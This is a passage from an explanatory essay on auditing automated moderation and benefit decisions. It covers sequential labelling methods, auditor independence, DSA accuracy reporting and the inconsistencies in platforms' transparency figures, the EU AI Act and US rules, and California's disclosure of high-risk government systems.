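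*Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026) gives a method for deciding how many disagreements to check. The developer first sets a tolerance for how much accuracy can change without mattering. Experts then label one case at a time, and the method keeps a running score for each of three possible conclusions: accuracy improved, worsened or stayed within the tolerance.

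Each score starts at 1 and changes like a gambler's money in a game where no bet is favourable if the conclusion is false. In that case, the score has at most a one-in-40 chance of ever reaching 40. Experts can stop as soon as the scores support a conclusion, and the overall chance of reaching a wrong one is at most 5%.

A language model acting as judge predicts which version is right and helps choose the cases to label. The judge's confident mistakes can change the result most, so Zhou and colleagues give even the cases where it is confident a minimum chance of being labelled. That minimum rises with how far the judge could have overstated the new version's advantage. Their method needed fewer labels than the alternatives in simulations and on two sets of question-answering data. Neither the simulations nor the data involved decisions under a written policy.

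Rerunning old claims tests only the automated part of a process. As D'Amour points out, software can decide a past case again, but nobody can observe how an official would have decided the same case with different advice. The agency's repair also sends claims with a blank wage field to officers, who ask for payslips that the old files don't contain. To test that step, the agency would have to assign new claims at random to the old and new procedures and have experts decide a sample from each.

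## Who checks the audit, and what does the law require?

The invented agency has so far run every part of its own audit. It drew the sample, trained the experts, named the error categories and chose what to publish. It could truthfully announce that 90% of its denials were correct, that 96.4% of all its decisions were correct, or that it never reversed 97% of its denials. If its funding depends on the figure it reports, as funding for the Board of Veterans' Appeals partly did, it has a reason to choose the highest.

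### Who can do the checking

*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) compares audit systems in fields such as finance, health and environmental protection to draw lessons for AI. It points out that people may call a consultant a "third party" even when the audited company hires and pays the consultant. The terms of an auditor's access, pay and publication matter more than what the auditor is called.

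| Auditor | Access | Independence | Incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal quality team | Case files and software | Low, because managers control its work and its reports | Find costly faults early, but protect the employer |
| Paid external auditor | Whatever the contract or the law provides | Partial, because the company usually chooses and pays it | Keep the client without damaging its own reputation |
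| Public auditor | Often a legal power to demand files | High, though it depends on public funding | Serve the legislature with limited staff |
| Outside researcher or journalist | Mostly public data | High | Publish striking findings, which may not be typical |

Independence doesn't guarantee a good audit. Raji and colleagues note that a US government institute tested facial recognition software for years without measuring differences between demographic groups. It began measuring them only after outside researchers had published their own audit, and then found that some groups were up to 100 times more likely to be misidentified than white men.

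Critics use the term *audit-washing* for audits that make a system look accountable without testing what people object to. Raji and colleagues give the example of Clearview AI, a facial recognition company that advertised 100% accuracy under a civil liberties group's test method. Much of the legal action against Clearview concerned how it had collected photographs of faces, which an accuracy test doesn't address. A benefits agency could do something similar by hiring an auditor to approve its complaints procedure without having anyone decide any denied claims again.

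Law can take some of these choices away from the organisation. Benefit Accuracy Measurement, for example, sets the sample sizes and the method for every US state.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) places its strictest duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Four of its articles bear on decision audits:

- Article 15 requires reports on automated moderation to include "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error".
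- Article 42 requires the largest platforms to break down the accuracy indicators by official EU language.
- Article 20 gives users an internal complaints system. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, and platforms can't make those decisions solely by automated means. The original removal can still be fully automated.
- Article 37 makes the largest platforms pay for an independent audit of their compliance at least once a year. The auditor's fee can't depend on the result.

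In November 2024, the European Commission adopted standard templates for the reports. The templates name three indicators, "the accuracy, precision and recall for automatically removed content", and require platforms to describe how they calculated them. The Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) says the first round was due in late February 2026.

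A sample of removed posts alone gives the same number for accuracy and precision, and it can't measure recall. To report all three, a platform therefore has to count other posts too, but the template's wording doesn't make clear which ones.

### Accuracy without a definition or a target

*Accounting for Trust and Safety* identifies three ways a platform could produce its accuracy indicator under these rules. It could have experts re-decide a sample of removals, count the removals that complaints didn't overturn, or describe its accuracy in words. Only the first method gives a figure that complaint records could contradict.

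If the invented agency chose the second way, it would report 97% accuracy. Nobody could use its 600 reversals to check that figure, because the agency would have calculated the figure from those reversals.

The DSA also doesn't require platforms to declare a target in advance, so a platform that reports 90% precision hasn't broken a promise, no matter how many decisions it reverses.

### Checking Instagram's reports against each other

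Outsiders can still test whether a platform's disclosures are consistent with each other. *From Reports to Reality* (Sekwenz, Wagner and de Bruijn, 2025) compares Instagram's first four DSA transparency reports, its first risk assessment and audit, and the DSA Transparency Database, to which platforms must send a record of each moderation decision.

They first compared the totals in each report with the categories listed. The first report gave 76.3 million removals, but the listed categories added up to only 4.9 million. The other 94% were "other violations" with no further explanation. The second report listed spam separately, at 29.6 million removals, so spam probably accounted for much of the "other violations" in the first.

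They then compared the reports with the database. The third report listed 18.0 million account terminations, while the database had 12.6 million for the same period. The fourth report listed 18.5 million, fewer than the 23.7 million in the database. Different definitions may explain some of the discrepancy, since the reports cover "terminations" and the database covers "restrictions".

Finally, Sekwenz and colleagues compared the reports over time and found that removals fell by 44% between the third and fourth, which they treat as unexplained. A shorter reporting period may explain the drop. The third report ended in September 2024, and Meta's *Transparency Report for Instagram* (2025) begins in January 2025, so the fourth apparently covered only three months. Removals per month would then have risen slightly, from about 2.0 million to 2.3 million. Such inconsistencies are good reasons to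 question a platform, but they don't establish that it misreported anything or that its decisions were wrong.

Instagram's paid auditor, Ernst & Young, had the access to investigate further. According to Sekwenz and colleagues, the firm noted in its 2024 audit that Instagram had no fully standardised process for reconciling its reports with the database, but didn't measure how much the two differed.

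Zornetta (2026) considers the Article 37 audits one of the DSA's most significant innovations, because platforms' reports had long been impossible to verify. KPMG, which conducts some of these audits, found in its *2024/2025 Digital Services Act Audit Report Analysis* (2026) that positive audit opinions rose from 72% to 79% in the second year, while negative opinions fell from 11% to 6%. These opinions concern compliance with legal duties, and a platform can comply with a duty to report its error rate even if that rate is high.

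### What the first harmonised reports show

Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, examined the first reports to use the new templates. They cover the second half of 2025. The platforms gave these overall figures for their own automated moderation:

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
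| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| YouTube, users' content | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |
| YouTube, advertisements | 97.7% | 96.3% | 99.96% |

Facebook reported accuracy that rounds to 100% and recall of 52%. Both can be true if nearly all the posts it counted were permitted, because missed violations would then be a tiny share of the total. YouTube's recall for users' content was under 1%, which would mean that its systems missed more than 99% of violations. The figure may instead reflect an unusual definition of a missed violation.

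Simple arithmetic shows that the platforms can't all have measured accuracy in the same way. For each correct removal, precision gives the number of wrong removals (1/precision − 1), and recall gives the number of missed violations (1/recall − 1). Accuracy is lowest when the test includes no permitted posts that stayed up:

lowest possible accuracy = 1 ÷ (1/precision + 1/recall − 1)

For Snapchat, this gives:

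1 ÷ (1/0.94 + 1/0.95 − 1) ≈ 90%

Snapchat reported 84%, so its three figures can't all describe the same set of decisions. TikTok's 91.8% is almost exactly its minimum of 91.7%, so if its figures describe one set, that set contained very few permitted posts that stayed up. Facebook's set must have contained a great many. Ranking Facebook above TikTok on accuracy would therefore mostly be a comparison of which posts each company chose to count.

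Even one company can publish different figures for precision. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put it at more than 87% on Instagram, compared with 97% in the harmonised report. The first figure is global and covers all removals in one quarter, while the second covers automated moderation in the EU over six months. Both may be right, but someone could quote either in an advertisement or a speech to legislators.

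The language figures were also incomplete. Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 official EU languages, and X covered seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country instead, and Pinterest gave no breakdown. Snapchat said it doesn't generally track the language of content. Country figures are a poor substitute where people post in several languages, because good results in the main language can hide poor results in another.

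Trujillo and colleagues also compared the reports with the database. YouTube reported 30.0 million removals and other actions that it took on its own initiative against users' content, but the database contained 0.17 million. X reported 20.9 million such actions under its own rules, none of which appeared in the database. Facebook's figures were much closer, at 172 million in its report and 184 million in the database.

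Researchers can check the database's counts, but they can't use it to re-decide cases because it doesn't contain the posts. Article 40(12) of the DSA gives researchers access to publicly accessible data, which generally excludes posts that a platform has removed, so it is easier for outsiders to look for violations still online than for wrongful removals. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *Auditing Meta and TikTok Research API Data Access under Article 40(12)*, note that earlier studies found shortcomings in the tools platforms provide for this access.

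### Duties for benefits, insurance and government

The EU's AI Act covers decisions outside social networks. The uses it classes as high-risk include assessing eligibility for public benefits, screening job applicants and pricing health insurance. Article 72 will require providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on each system's performance throughout its life. Under Article 26, organisations that use the systems will have to monitor their operation and keep their logs for at least six months.

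An amendment has postponed these duties until December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, and until August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws regulate, such as medical devices. Neither article requires an outside body to decide a sample of cases again.

The US Office of Management and Budget set rules for federal agencies' use of AI in memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025. The memorandum calls AI "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems before use, assess their likely impact, monitor them and offer people a way to appeal. They had a year to comply, and must stop using any system that doesn't meet the requirements unless they grant it a waiver. The memorandum doesn't set a sample size or a maximum error rate, and it doesn't govern systems that states or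 private insurers run for themselves.

### Systems that nobody declares

Outside auditors also have to know that a system exists. A 2023 California law requires state agencies to disclose each year the "high-risk" automated systems they use to assist or replace human decisions on matters such as benefits, jobs and criminal justice. In the first year, the agencies reported none. In June 2026, the state's technology department reported six, according to CalMatters' *California admits using high-risk AI*.

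The six systems include COMPAS, which predicts whether prisoners will reoffend, and software that checks unemployment claims for fraud. Several weren't new. The corrections department had used COMPAS for at least a decade, and the employment department's fraud software had paused benefits for 600,000 people around the end of 2020.

The technology department said it found more systems because it had met with agencies and questioned them about their answers. The first survey had relied more on each agency's own judgment of whether its software was high-risk. Journalists could challenge the original answer because other public documents mentioned some of the systems. If no document had mentioned a system, nobody outside could have challenged its omission or asked for a sample of its decisions.

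The new list may still be incomplete. Agencies first flagged six other systems as high-risk, but the state later decided they weren't. CalMatters notes that the report leaves out several generative AI projects, although a tool that drafts documents may not meet the law's definition.

### The costs of publishing more

Privacy is a serious objection to publishing audit samples. Removing names from the invented agency's files may not protect someone who was the only person a small employer dismissed that month. Publishing a post that a platform removed for harassment would expose the victim again. The DSA database avoids this by leaving out the posts.

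Publishing thresholds can help people evade them. If fraudsters knew the score at which the agency's software sends a claim for investigation, they could adjust their claims to fall just below it. But knowing the agency's error target of no more than 2% wrong denials doesn't help anyone submit a false claim.

Detailed reporting also costs money. If a platform audited 400 decisions for every combination of ten policy areas and 24 languages, it would need 96,000 expert decisions for each report. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* suggests requiring targets only where there are enough cases to make the check informative, and publishing the share of the platform's work that has a target. It also warns that platforms may choose targets so lax that they can't miss them, and proposes that platforms publish the targets they use internally.

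An agency could reduce the privacy and evasion risks by showing complete files and thresholds to an auditor in confidence and publishing only its target, the sampling method, and the counts of right, wrong and unsettled decisions. The public would then have to trust the auditor's reading of files it couldn't see, so the agency shouldn't be free to choose the auditor or to dismiss the auditor over an unwelcome result.
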